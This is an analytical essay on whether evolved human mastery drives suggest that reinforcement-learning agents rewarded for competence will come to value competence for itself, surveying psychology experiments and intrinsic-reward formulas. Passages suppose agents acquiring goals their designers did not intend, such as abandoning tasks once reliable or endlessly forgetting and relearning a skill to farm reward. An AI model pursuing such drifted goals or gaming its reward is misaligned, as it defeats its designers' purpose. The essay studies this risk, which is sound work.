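# Limits of inferring learned-agent goals from evolved human mastery drives

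## Human mastery motivation and the inference drawn from it

A mastery drive is the tendency to seek and enjoy becoming able to do things, apart from any further payoff. Psychologists have written about it since the early twentieth century. The usual explanation is that it evolved because an animal that explores and practises when it is safe and fed has skills to use when food runs short or a predator appears. People also perfect skills that have no such use. An amateur cellist, for example, may spend years on a difficult suite that nobody else will ever hear. Some people who think about artificial intelligence (AI) take this as a precedent. They reason that evolution produced a drive towards competence because competence was useful, and that creatures with that drive came to want competence for itself, so an artificial agent whose designers reward it for becoming competent may do the same.

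Much of the early evidence came from animals, and the best-known case is a 1950 experiment with rhesus monkeys. Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues gave the monkeys a complicated mechanical puzzle with latches to undo. Opening it earned them neither food nor water, but they worked at it for many hours and learned to unlatch it without error, as the computer scientist Andrew Barto recounts in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012). Hunger cannot have been the motive, since Harlow's monkeys learned complicated tasks without being deprived of food or water, according to Sidowski and Lindsley in *Harry Frederick Harlow*, a memoir for the US National Academies. Harlow and his colleagues concluded that monkeys have a "strong and persistent manipulation drive".

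The monkeys worked at the latches without a reward and became skilled, but the experiment doesn't show whether they wanted the skill. A monkey that simply liked moving metal parts would also have improved.

### White's proposal

Harlow's result did not fit easily with the leading theory of motivation at the time, that of the behaviourist Clark Hull. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, in *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, list the four bodily needs on which Hull based his theory: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. In Hull's theory, an unmet need produces a drive, the drive energises behaviour, and whatever behaviour reduces the drive grows stronger. Things that regularly accompany the reduction acquire some of the same power to strengthen behaviour, which Hull called secondary reinforcement.

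Solving a puzzle meets none of the four needs, and other findings were also anomalous. Rats in a 1930 experiment by Henry Nissen crossed an electrified grid to reach a part of a maze they had not seen. In 1953 Robert Butler found that monkeys would learn to tell objects apart when the only reward was a chance to look around. Ryan and colleagues review several repairs that Hull's defenders tried. One was that novelty causes anxiety and exploring relieves it, but frightened animals generally explored less. Another was that exploring had led to food in the past and so became a secondary reinforcer, but young animals explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that connection. The easiest repair was to add more drives, and by the early 1960s the literature contained an exploratory drive, a visual-exploration drive, a manipulation drive and a drive to avoid boredom.

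Robert White, a personality psychologist at Harvard, argued in *Motivation reconsidered* (1959) that adding drives in this way would make the concept of a drive unrecognisable. In Barto's summary, White's reasons were that the new "drives" do not arise from a deficit in the body's tissues and that they fade gradually, whereas hunger ends with a meal. An increase in them can also be rewarding, as when an exploring animal seeks novelty, whereas on Hull's principle only a decrease should be rewarding.

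White proposed grouping exploration, manipulation and play together because they all lead to competence, by which he meant effective interaction with the environment. He called the urge towards competence effectance motivation. He described it as what the nervous system "wants to do when it is otherwise unoccupied", and it fills the waking time that hunger, thirst and danger leave free. A feeling of efficacy, the satisfaction of having produced an effect, sustains it. White thought Hull's theory was incomplete, not false. His other target was psychoanalysis. Harvard University's short biography, *Robert Winthrop White*, contrasts his emphasis on competence with the attention that psychoanalysts of the time gave to sex and aggression. White's idea had forerunners, such as Karl Groos, who wrote in 1901 of the wish "to be ourselves the producers of effects", but later researchers built on White's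 paper. Among them were Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who made competence one of three basic needs in their self-determination theory.

White also explained why such a motive should exist. In a 1966 passage quoted in William Bergquist's *I Dreamed I Was Flying*, White imagines a creature that handles things out of curiosity and so builds up knowledge and skill. In a later crisis of hunger or danger, this competence might determine whether the creature survives. Young animals play "for the fun of it", White wrote, and the play serves "a serious biological purpose". The fun is the animal's motive, while the purpose is the drive's function, meaning the effect for which evolution selected it. The animal need not know about that function.

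The mechanism, according to Barto, is that skills are reusable. An animal with a broad stock of them can tackle a new problem by combining and adjusting them, which is much faster than starting from elementary movements. He suggests that this is a major reason why the long human childhood is beneficial. A simulation by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the argument some support. They tested many possible reward schemes and scored each by how well its simulated learners did on a separate measure of evolutionary fitness across a range of environments. In Barto's reading of this line of work, schemes that also reward exploration and play can beat schemes that reward only behaviour closely tied to survival and reproduction, because what the learner picks up helps it later in life. This shows how selection could favour such a drive, but not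 that the human drive arose this way.

### Reward signals, policies and goals

The simulation belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Its basic vocabulary is small. An agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action; the state changes; and a component that engineers call the critic issues a number, the reward signal, which scores what has just happened. The rule by which the agent picks actions in each state is its policy. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

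$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r$ is the reward signal at each step, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight on later rewards falls, and the total $G_t$ is the return.

Suppose that a simulated robot arm has to open one of Harlow's latches, and that the critic issues 1 when the latch opens and 0 otherwise. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Gradient training changes the weights in small steps. The arm tries the latch many times, the training procedure estimates which small change to the weights would raise the expected return, and it makes that change. With $\theta$ for the weights, $J(\theta)$ for the expected return and $\alpha$ for the size of the step, the rule is

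$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

After enough training steps, the network is likely to make the movements that tended to open the latch. The reward signal affects the network through this adjustment. The network never has to receive the signal as an input, and the developers can stop computing it after training.

This machinery does not determine what the critic scores. The critic can score a task set by someone outside, such as opening a latch, or compute an intrinsic reward, which depends on the agent's own learning, novelty or skill. For example, it might ignore whether the latch is open and issue a positive number whenever the arm's failure rate over its last hundred attempts has dropped. That would be a competence reward, an intrinsic reward tied to skill. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed early versions of artificial curiosity in 1991, pointed out that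 the same learning process works for both external and intrinsic rewards.

Barto argues that what a reinforcement-learning engineer calls the agent corresponds to the part of an animal that learns from reward, and that the critic corresponds to another part of the same animal's nervous system. The brain produces a reward signal in response to food, just as it does in response to a solved puzzle, so every reward signal an animal has is internal. Intrinsic and ordinary rewards therefore cannot be distinguished by whether they come from inside or outside the animal. Barto and his colleagues distinguish them by how directly the rewarded activity leads to evolutionary success. Eating contributes to it fairly directly, while play does so through a long and uncertain series of steps, and there is a continuum between them.

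*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines intrinsic goals as things we want for their own sake, and instrumental goals as things we want because they help us get something else. Both are things an agent pursues, whereas an intrinsic reward is part of how the agent was trained. The shared adjective makes intrinsic goals and intrinsic rewards easy to confuse. The arm rewarded for reducing its failures could earn the same reward whichever of three things it learned. It might represent its own skill and choose actions because they improve that skill, which would make competence one of its goals. It might equally have acquired a set of habits that happened to produce improvement during training, or something like a liking for rattling latches.

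### Behaviour, drive and valued end

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws a related distinction for curiosity in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He is responding to a claim he often hears from economists and technologists, that an AI will surely be curious as we are because a mind without curiosity cannot learn. Soares thinks this conflates three things: behaviours such as noticing a surprise and attending to it until it makes sense, the evolved drive that produces those behaviours in humans, and the value people place on curiosity for its own sake as part of a good life. An AI probably needs the behaviours to get anything done, but it does not follow that it will have the drive, let alone value curiosity as an end.

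The same distinction applies to mastery. Practising scales is a behaviour, and a student may do it reluctantly to pass an examination. A pull towards getting better, with pleasure in improving, is a drive. Valuing mastery as an end goes further, and a person can have the drive without it. Somebody who cannot put down a puzzle game, and wishes they could, feels the pull without thinking the skill worth having. The cellist practises, feels the pull, and would be sorry to lose it. Harlow's monkeys showed the behaviour, and the long hours they spent on it without a food reward are good evidence of some drive, but opening a latch does not show that they valued anything as an end.

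*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how an agent could get the benefits of curiosity without being curious. The agent can estimate the value of information, meaning how much a discovery would help it achieve its goals. One objection is that curiosity is most useful where no estimate is possible, as when someone pokes at an odd patch of soil for no reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can learn from past cases that odd patches are sometimes worth checking, and adopt a policy of checking them when doing so takes little effort. For such an agent, adding pleasure to the search would be like a person taking a drug to enjoy opening car doors. Similarly, an agent that can foresee which skills it will need could practice them for that reason and stop when they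 are good enough.

This argument counters the claim that any capable mind will value competence for its own sake because competence helps with everything. It is weaker against the case that matters here, in which designers have deliberately rewarded the agent for becoming skilled. Such training might install something like a drive even though the agent could have become skilled without one.

### The inference in four steps

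With these terms in place the inference looks like this.

1. Natural selection favoured a competence drive in our ancestors because skill served survival and reproduction.
2. People now pursue mastery for its own sake, including in cases where it does nothing for survival or reproduction.
3. Artificial agents that receive competence rewards in training are shaped in a relevantly similar way.
4. So these agents will come to want competence for itself, beyond the purpose for which their designers rewarded it.

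Step 2 describes a drive that evolved because it aided reproductive success but still directs behaviour where it no longer does. Step 4 predicts that the machine will likewise have a drive that directs its behaviour even where this no longer serves the designers' purpose.

The word "will" in step 4 covers claims of very different strength. The most modest is that this can happen. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the term "intrinsification" for an instrumental goal becoming intrinsic, and calls it feasible in AI agents. One human example gives considerable support to this claim, because it shows that at least one process that shapes minds has had this result. A stronger claim is that the outcome is likely. A commenter on Soares's post argues roughly this about curiosity, predicting that powerful AI systems will have curiosity drives by default because such drives effectively improve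 an agent's models and abilities through self-play, and that developers would have to work hard to avoid them. This prediction is only about drives, and an agent with a curiosity drive might still not value curiosity as an end. The human case gives weaker support to any claim of likelihood, because humans are a single lineage and nobody knows how often a similar process would end differently.

The boldest version of the inference is that the agent will probably come to want competence in particular. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to a scenario about the near future of AI, considers which goals a hypothetical advanced system called Agent-3 would acquire in training. Its candidates include the goals in a written specification, the goals the developers had in mind, and distorted versions of either. An agent rewarded for growing more skilled might adopt any of these goals, or come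 to want the reward itself. Predicting that it will want competence requires a reason to expect that goal over the others. The fact that evolved creatures pursue their drives beyond the functions those drives serve does not provide one, because this also happens with drives unrelated to competence, as when people eat sweet things past the point of nourishment.

The first of the four steps is disputed, though less than the others. Singh and colleagues judge that most of the evidence favours an innate motive for exploration and manipulation over one that each animal acquires by association with food or safety. Exactly what is innate remains uncertain. Schmidhuber holds that intrinsic motivation exists to improve an agent's predictions of the world, with control as a by-product, while Barto thinks that control came first and that prediction is useful only because it serves control. Others have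 explained a good deal of exploration without mentioning competence. In 1957 William Dember and two colleagues let rats run in a figure-of-eight track with a plainer loop and a more complex one. Rats that first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the more complex one, while shifts in the opposite direction were rare. Dember proposed that animals seek slightly more complexity than they are used to. If that is the inherited drive, the monkeys' skill with latches was a side effect, and the human case is a precedent for wanting something other than mastery.

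People do practise for love of it, but step 2's claim that this does nothing for fitness is doubtful. The route from play to reproductive success is long and hard to trace, so an activity can look pointless and still have helped, on average, over many generations. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne allowed for this when he defined playful behaviour as having no biological function "that we can clearly recognize". The step holds if it is about particular people, since the cellist's tenth year on the suite is unlikely to leave her with more descendants. It is much less certain that the drive as a whole has stopped improving fitness.

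The inference depends mostly on step 3, which also draws the strongest objections. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay from Human Progress, argues that people expect digital agents to have the same architecture of goals as evolved ones because, until recently, the only goal-directed agents anyone knew were products of natural selection. Another reply to Soares argues that a kitten must play because no one can copy a trained cat's brain into it, whereas a robot cat can start with its predecessors' finished weights and has no need to play. This shows why a designer might omit a competence reward, but less about what happens when the designer uses one. The common framework supports the inference, since it treats the critic's number as doing for an artificial learner roughly what a brain's reward signal does for an animal. However, *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need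 for Competence* (2025) notes that computational work on intrinsic motivation drew on psychology and then advanced largely without it, in pursuit of aims such as coping with tasks where reward is rare.

Someone who accepts all this can still resist step 4. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that large language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into what they ultimately want, "just like humans did". But they think it more likely that a superintelligent mind would end up investigating things for purely instrumental reasons, because an agent that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation when it had the chance. Whether it would do so depends on whether it valued the drive or merely had it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that goals can drift in this way if agents keep adapting to their surroundings, but not if training leaves them essentially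 fixed.

The argument can also fail more simply, if "competence" changes meaning between the steps. White used the word for effective dealings with the environment in general, while the robot arm's critic measured a falling failure rate on a single latch.

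## Four things that competence can mean

Psychologists have not settled on one meaning of competence. Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory treats it as a single thing, but Sebastian Deterding and three colleagues found four meanings in the theory's texts from 1985 to 2023. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* adopts their list and looks for a reinforcement-learning reward to match each meaning.

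| Facet | What a person notices | The amateur cellist's version |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | An action of theirs has caused something, intended or not | The bow moves and the string sounds |
| Skill use | There is a chance to use a skill, or they are using one | A slow passage lets her use her vibrato |
| Task performance | They are doing well at something they set out to do, and it takes skill | She gets through the suite without a slip |
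| Capacity growth | Their skills have become stronger or more numerous | A passage that defeated her in spring is easy by autumn |

The four can occur separately, though one word seems enough because they tend to occur together in ordinary practice. A toddler banging a saucepan enjoys effectance but may not be getting better at anything. Someone who has played the same piece flawlessly for years performs well without growing. A beginner who makes fewer mistakes each week is growing, even though they still perform badly.

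### A reward for each facet

For effectance, the match is a 2020 system called RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration. It pays an agent for the size of the change that its action makes:

$$r_t = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \rVert}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, and $\phi$ is a learned summary of the state that keeps only the features the agent can influence. $N$ is the number of times the agent has visited the new state. A movement that changes the summary by one unit earns a reward of 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. This decline fits White's original idea, which required the effects to be novel, although recent texts in self-determination theory have dropped that condition. The robot arm of the previous section could earn this reward by knocking the latch around without learning to open it.

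Skill use has two halves. For noticing that one is using a skill, the match is a system called DIAYN, after the title of the paper that introduced it, *Diversity Is All You Need*. The agent starts with a fixed number of skills that are only labels. The system picks a label $g$ at random, the agent acts, and a second network, the discriminator, guesses from the resulting state which label is in force. The reward is

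$$r_t = \log q(g \mid s_{t+1}),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right label. If the discriminator is torn evenly between two skills the reward is about −0.69, and if it is certain of the right one the reward is 0, the maximum. The agent therefore does best by making its skills easy to tell apart. Simulated bodies trained in this way learned to run, walk, hop and flip without any outside task. They earned the reward for being distinctive, so falling over in a recognisable manner would count as a skill too.

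One match for noticing an opportunity to use a skill is Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), which takes the starting situation into account. Its reward is $\log q(g \mid s_0, s_t) - \log p(g \mid s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, $s_t$ is here the state in which the skill ends, and $p$ is the probability that the agent would have picked this skill from that start. If the discriminator $q$ identifies the skill with certainty, a skill that the agent picks one time in ten earns 2.3, and one that it picks nine times in ten earns 0.1. This pushes the agent to keep using a wide range of skills, though in practice it sometimes settles on a few.

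Task performance looks closest to the everyday meaning of competence. In a system called RIG, for Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals, the agent makes up a state it might reach and the reward is minus the distance that remains:

$$r_t = -\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(g) \rVert$$

The full version can weight some dimensions more than others. This reward does not depend on how hard a goal is to reach, so an agent that imagines a goal it has already reached scores as well as one that has struggled to reach a distant goal.

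Capacity growth can mean more skills or stronger ones. A system that Barto, Singh and a colleague described in 2004 adds a skill to the agent's stock whenever something happens that the designers have marked as salient, such as a light coming on. The agent then learns how to make it happen again. Its reward is proportional to $1 - P$, where $P$ is roughly how firmly the agent expected to reach that event directly, so the reward is largest for a complete surprise and zero for a fully expected event. The agent is rewarded for the surprise, while the skill is added automatically. The reward that corresponds to stronger skills is learning progress, the rate at which an agent is improving.

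Learning progress also fits parts of two other facets, because an agent can use it to spot good opportunities to practise or to find tasks that demand the right level of skill. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* takes this overlap as a reason to treat competence as one need, but finds it unclear how effectance, a growing range of skills, and doing well at a chosen task relate to one another or to the rest. An argument that starts from "the" human competence drive could therefore be right about one of these quantities and wrong about the others, and an engineer who adds "a competence reward" might be adding any of them.

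### Learning progress and its rivals

Let $C_i(t)$ be an agent's recent success rate on goal $i$, meaning the share of its last several attempts that worked. Learning progress over a time window $w$ is the change in that estimate:

$$LP_i(t) = C_i(t) - C_i(t - w)$$

Suppose the robot arm's success rate on a latch is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 over five blocks of practice. A reward for success equals those values. A reward for progress equals the differences between them, which are 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Now a second latch appears, on which the arm succeeds only 0.2 of the time. Under the success reward, switching would cut the arm's reward from 0.9 a block to 0.2, and mastering the new latch equally well would only bring it back to 0.9. Under the progress reward, the arm receives nothing for staying with the first latch, but receives a reward on the second as soon as it begins to improve.

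An agent might internalise one of these rewards and come to pursue the rewarded quantity for its own sake. If it internalised success, it would want to keep succeeding, so it would stay with latches it could open and prefer easy ones. If it internalised progress, it would want to keep improving, so it would abandon each latch at about the point where its designers could start to rely on the agent to open it. It would need a steady supply of things it could not yet do, and might not mind losing the skills it already had. Similarly, the psychologist Gordon Allport observed that people's skills often stop motivating them once perfected.

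The four progress rewards add up to 0.7, which is the last success rate minus the first. The values in between always cancel, so if early and late rewards count equally, an agent gains nothing by letting a skill decay and then recovering it. Even so, machine-learning researchers commonly ignore the sign and reward the size of the change. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) explain why in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*. When the arm starts to forget a latch, its success rate falls and its progress becomes negative, so a signed reward would steer it away from the skill that most needs practice. The same thing happens when the latch changes and the old technique stops working. In both cases, rewarding the size of the change sends the arm back to practise the latch.

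Chartouny and colleagues think absolute progress is also a more promising account of people. They cite a 2012 experiment by Anne Collins and Etienne Koechlin in which exploratory responses rose from 5 per cent to 40 per cent within three or four trials of a change in the task, then slowly subsided. But dropping the sign means that losing competence is rewarded too. If competence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then recovers to 0.9, the total reward is 0.8. An agent that wanted absolute progress for its own sake could get it by endlessly forgetting and relearning how to open a single latch.

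In practice, engineers often use progress to choose what an agent will work on. CURIOUS, a 2019 system in which a simulated robot arm learns to move cubes, divides its possible goals into $N$ groups. The arm tests itself on each group, recording 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and then picks group $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1 - \varepsilon)\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}.$$

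The small number $\varepsilon$ ensures that the arm occasionally practises every group. With four groups, absolute progress of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, and $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the arm would practise them 65, 25, 5 and 5 per cent of the time. It spends little time on groups it has already mastered or cannot yet begin to learn.

Another family of rewards concerns prediction. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) calls these rewards knowledge-based, and reserves "competence-based" for rewards that an agent earns by achieving goals it has set itself. The simplest knowledge-based reward is the agent's prediction error, which leads it to seek out whatever surprises it. Suppose the arm's errors in predicting how a latch will move are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 over five blocks of trials, and a machine beside the latch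 tosses a fair coin. The best forecast for the coin is one half, which is wrong by 0.5 every time. From the third block onwards, the coin gives more reward than the latch, and it will always give that reward even though the agent can learn nothing from it.

Engineers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that stays in front of a screen of random static. Rewarding progress in prediction avoids the problem, because the error in predicting the coin never falls. Rewarding novelty does not avoid it when the noise keeps producing new sights. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* that artificial agents seeking surprise or novelty remain attracted to randomness, while agents seeking information gain (improvement in their model of the world) eventually stop seeking it out.

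### Which quantity people follow

Learning progress began as a practical device for artificial agents. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, recounts that Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer then proposed that the human brain computes it too, so that a person's curiosity about a task is proportional to their progress on it. Experimenters have therefore tested how well engineers' formulas fit data from people. A good fit shows that a formula did better than the rivals it was compared with, but it does not show that the brain calculates it.

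In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed the choices of 382 people in an online game. Players chose among four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods a monster liked. Rules of differing complexity determined the answers for three families, and the answers for the fourth were random. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, players made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 only had to finish. Everyone earned one dollar however they played.

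Ten and colleagues then modelled the appeal of each family as a weighted sum of the player's success rate $C$ and absolute progress, both calculated from the player's last 15 guesses on that family. Absolute progress compared the first ten of those guesses with the last nine.

$$U = w_C\, C + w_{LP}\, LP$$

This model beat versions with only one of the two quantities for 74 per cent of the players without a learning goal and 71 per cent of those with a learning goal. Progress therefore helps explain people's choices beyond what success explains, even when nobody has asked them to learn.

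The average weights, however, were smaller in magnitude for progress than for success. On a scale from −1 to 1, players without a learning goal gave success an average weight of 0.26 and progress 0.08. They favoured what they were already good at, and made 33 per cent of their choices from the easiest family, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. Players with a learning goal gave success an average weight of −0.23 and progress 0.06. They favoured what they were failing at, so they made 37 per cent of their choices from the random family. Individuals varied widely around these averages. Of the players whose choices mainly tracked progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who were mainly drawn to low success.

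The progress formula is slightly prone to noise. Applied to 15 tosses of a fair coin, it gives an average "progress" of about 0.14, because it drops the sign and chance fluctuations no longer cancel out. Some of what is classified in the model as a preference for progress, or as indifference to it, may therefore be a response to luck.

In an earlier experiment, in 2014, Adrien Baranes, Oudeyer and Jacqueline Gottlieb let adults choose among 64 games and asked them how much they were improving. Their answers did not predict which games they chose next. Players moved from easier games to harder ones and generally preferred new games to familiar ones. Poli, Meyer and colleagues suspected that people report their own progress poorly, so in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022) they estimated it from behaviour. Their 55 participants,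 mostly young adults, guessed where one of three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. Participants could change character at any time, and correct guesses earned nothing.

People tended to stay with a character while their predictions were improving. An increase of one standard deviation in progress cut the rate of switching by about 12 per cent. When they switched, expected progress helped to predict which character they chose, but novelty had a stronger influence. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 1.27 for expected progress and by 2.39 for novelty, though novelty mattered less as the game went on. The same team found both influences in 102 Dutch four-year-olds playing a similar touchscreen game (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*). Finding the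 pattern at this age suggests that it does not depend on schooling, although adults have already given four-year-olds plenty of praise for learning things. In both studies, progress meant getting better at predicting where something would appear, so the results are evidence about knowledge at least as much as about skill.

Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to skill by letting 175 undergraduates set their own goals. The students played alchemists, chose which of six potions to make on each of 144 trials, and searched for the right sequence of ingredients. The ordinary progress formula works badly for puzzles like this. Someone trying numbers on a combination lock fails every time until the last, so their success rate stays at zero, yet each failure rules out a combination. Molinaro and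 colleagues therefore defined latent learning progress as

$$LLP = 1 - \frac{\text{sequences tried}}{\text{sequences possible}},$$

which starts at 1, falls as the search narrows, and drops to 0 when the player finds the recipe. A model using success and latent progress best described about 63 per cent of the students. Replacing latent progress with the ordinary kind gave a model that best described only 12 per cent. (*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models choose differently in a version of the same game.)

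Despite its name, this quantity measures how much of the search remains, not how fast anyone is improving. Students favoured potions that they had not yet made but were close to working out. Someone who wanted to improve would choose this way, but so would someone who wanted the satisfaction of solving a puzzle, which belongs to task performance. After solving everything, some students began alternating between potions, as if to check that they still remembered the recipes, which looks more like an interest in keeping skills than in gaining them. Another eight kept choosing a few potions that they could already make.

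The evidence on enjoyment is more mixed than the evidence on choice. In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025) analysed nearly 1.8 million player votes on levels of three video games: a programming puzzle, a car-racing game and *Super Mario Maker*. Levels of medium difficulty were the most popular in all three. A taste for progress would produce this pattern, since people learn little from levels that are trivial or hopeless, but the data lacked the individual histories needed to measure progress. *Super Mario Maker* players also liked very easy levels, and preferred levels about as hard as they had expected.

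Brändle and colleagues followed this with two experiments that paid people the same whatever they did. In one, 98 people guessed the next number from machines that ranged from almost constant to almost random, and stayed longest with a machine between the extremes. In the other, 44 people uncovered numbered tiles in a grid, and stayed longer when the hidden pattern was moderately predictable. They also stayed longer when the numbers were higher, although the numbers didn't affect their pay. The researchers take this as a sign that people enjoy success as well as progress. They also point out that people enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube they mastered long ago, while someone revising for a dull exam makes progress without enjoying it.

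*Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* (Cutting, Deterding and colleagues, 2023) found that even difficulty relative to skill had no significant effect on players' enjoyment or engagement. The 311 participants played a tactical game against a computer opponent that adjusted its strength to keep difficulty at a set level relative to their skill, and they did not notice the adjustment. Brändle and colleagues interpret the result as support for the view that learning progress drives enjoyment. They argue that the adjustment kept players from experiencing progress, and that this removed the usual preference for medium difficulty. That is possible, but the result fits equally well with the simpler view that difficulty matters less to enjoyment than theorists had supposed.

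The strongest challenge comes from a 2025 experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues, who built a version of the noisy-TV trap for people. Their 57 participants clicked through a maze of images to find a goal worth two, three or four Swiss francs, which they had to reach five times. Fifty of the maze's 58 ordinary images belonged to a region where most moves led to a random image, and people kept going back there. Participants who had found only the two-franc goal had reason to keep looking for a better one, but their searches were as long in the fifth round as in the second, even though by then they could have worked out that searching the region was useless. Some participants who already knew the way to the four-franc goal also wandered there.

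A model based on novelty-seeking described these choices better than models based on seeking information gain or surprise, though Modirshanechi and colleagues say that their model may not reflect how people think. Confusion about the maze is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 30 of the 57 could draw the entire route to the goal afterwards. The experiment counts against the idea that human exploration always follows learning. It is less informative about why someone keeps practising the cello, because the participants were searching for money and had no skill to perfect.

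### How the rewards used in AI compare

Of the four facets, capacity growth, in the sense of skills becoming stronger, has the best support from human studies. Progress predicts what adults and small children choose in several games, including games where nobody asked them to learn. Its influence is modest, though. Choices also reflect a liking for success, which belongs to task performance, and a liking for novelty, which counts as competence only if one follows White in including it in effectance. None of these experiments set out to compare all four facets. They also lasted only a session, while musicians and chess players practice for years, so they are better evidence about why people start practicing than about why some continue for years.

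The competence rewards used in AI match this only in part. DIAYN rewards distinctive behaviour and RIG rewards closeness to a goal, but neither rewards improvement itself. CURIOUS is a closer match because it tracks absolute progress. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) also uses progress, combined with energy use, to decide which task a system should train on next. But in CURIOUS, progress only determines what the arm practises, and the reward that adjusts the policy's weights is for reaching the chosen goal. If that training gave the arm an intrinsic goal at all, the goal would more likely be to succeed than to improve.

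An engineer could instead reward the policy directly for progress, as the critic in the previous section did by rewarding a falling failure rate. That would bring the machine's reward closer to the best-supported human reward. It would also make the arm less like the cellist in one respect, because she still plays the suite in her tenth year, when she can have little progress left to make.

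## Competence motives that are built in and those that are acquired

A cellist could come to want mastery for itself in two ways. Using and improving skills may be innately rewarding to humans, so that she never had to learn to enjoy it. Or she may have started practising for another reason, such as pleasing a teacher, and carried on after that reason had gone. Only in the second case did a means become an end during her lifetime. Anyone arguing from people to artificial agents has to specify which of these origins they are relying on.

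### Whether exploration is a learned reward

The first history makes competence a primary reward, meaning one built into the learner. Psychologists had to rule out the possibility that it is only a secondary reward of Hull's kind, which predicts a primary one such as food. Reinforcement learning has an exact version of this process. In a standard method called Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After every step it moves the estimate towards what it has just experienced:

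$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the state it has reached, $b$ ranges over the actions it could take next, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the estimate changes. Suppose opening a box earns a reward of 1, no further reward follows, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. With enough experience, the step that takes the agent to the box acquires a value of 0.99, and the step before that a value of about 0.98, although neither step earns any reward. The agent uses these learned values to choose its actions, as if they were rewards.

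Acquired motives also depend on the original reward continuing. If the box stops giving rewards, each attempt multiplies the learned value of opening it by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the value falls from 1 to about 0.12 after 20 attempts. Animals show the same pattern, which psychologists call extinction. A signal that once predicted food stops motivating them unless food sometimes follows it.

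Singh and colleagues report that the chance to explore keeps its power to motivate without being paired again with food or another primary reward. Like the young animals that posed a problem for Hull's theory, children explore very soon after birth, as Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*.

The evidence from infancy is strong for exploration, but it is not enough to show that the motive for competence is built in. Reaching for everything in sight does not show that a baby wants to do any one thing well, and nobody can observe a newborn perfecting a skill.

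### A search for the best reward

If evolution did build in such a reward, it must have done better than simply rewarding animals for surviving and reproducing. The simulations by Singh and colleagues show how that could happen through two searches, one inside the other. Within its lifetime, an agent searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Outside that lifetime, a second search compares reward functions, the rules that determine what the agent gets rewarded for, and keeps the one whose agents end up fittest. In symbols, the best reward function for an agent $A$ is

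$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E\rangle}\left\{F(h)\right\}.$$

In the formula, $F(h)$ is the fitness of one life history $h$, which agent $A$ produces by learning from a candidate reward $r_A$ in an environment $E$. The two $\mathbb{E}$ symbols take averages, first over the lives the agent might lead in that environment and then over the environments it might be born into, which occur with probabilities $P$. The search tries every candidate in the set $\mathcal{R}_A$ and picks the one with the highest average. The agent never receives fitness as a signal and learns only from $r_A$, which need not be defined in terms of fitness.

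One of the candidate reward functions rewards fitness directly, so the best candidate does at least as well as that one. Whether it does better, and what it rewards when it does, depends on the agent and its environment.

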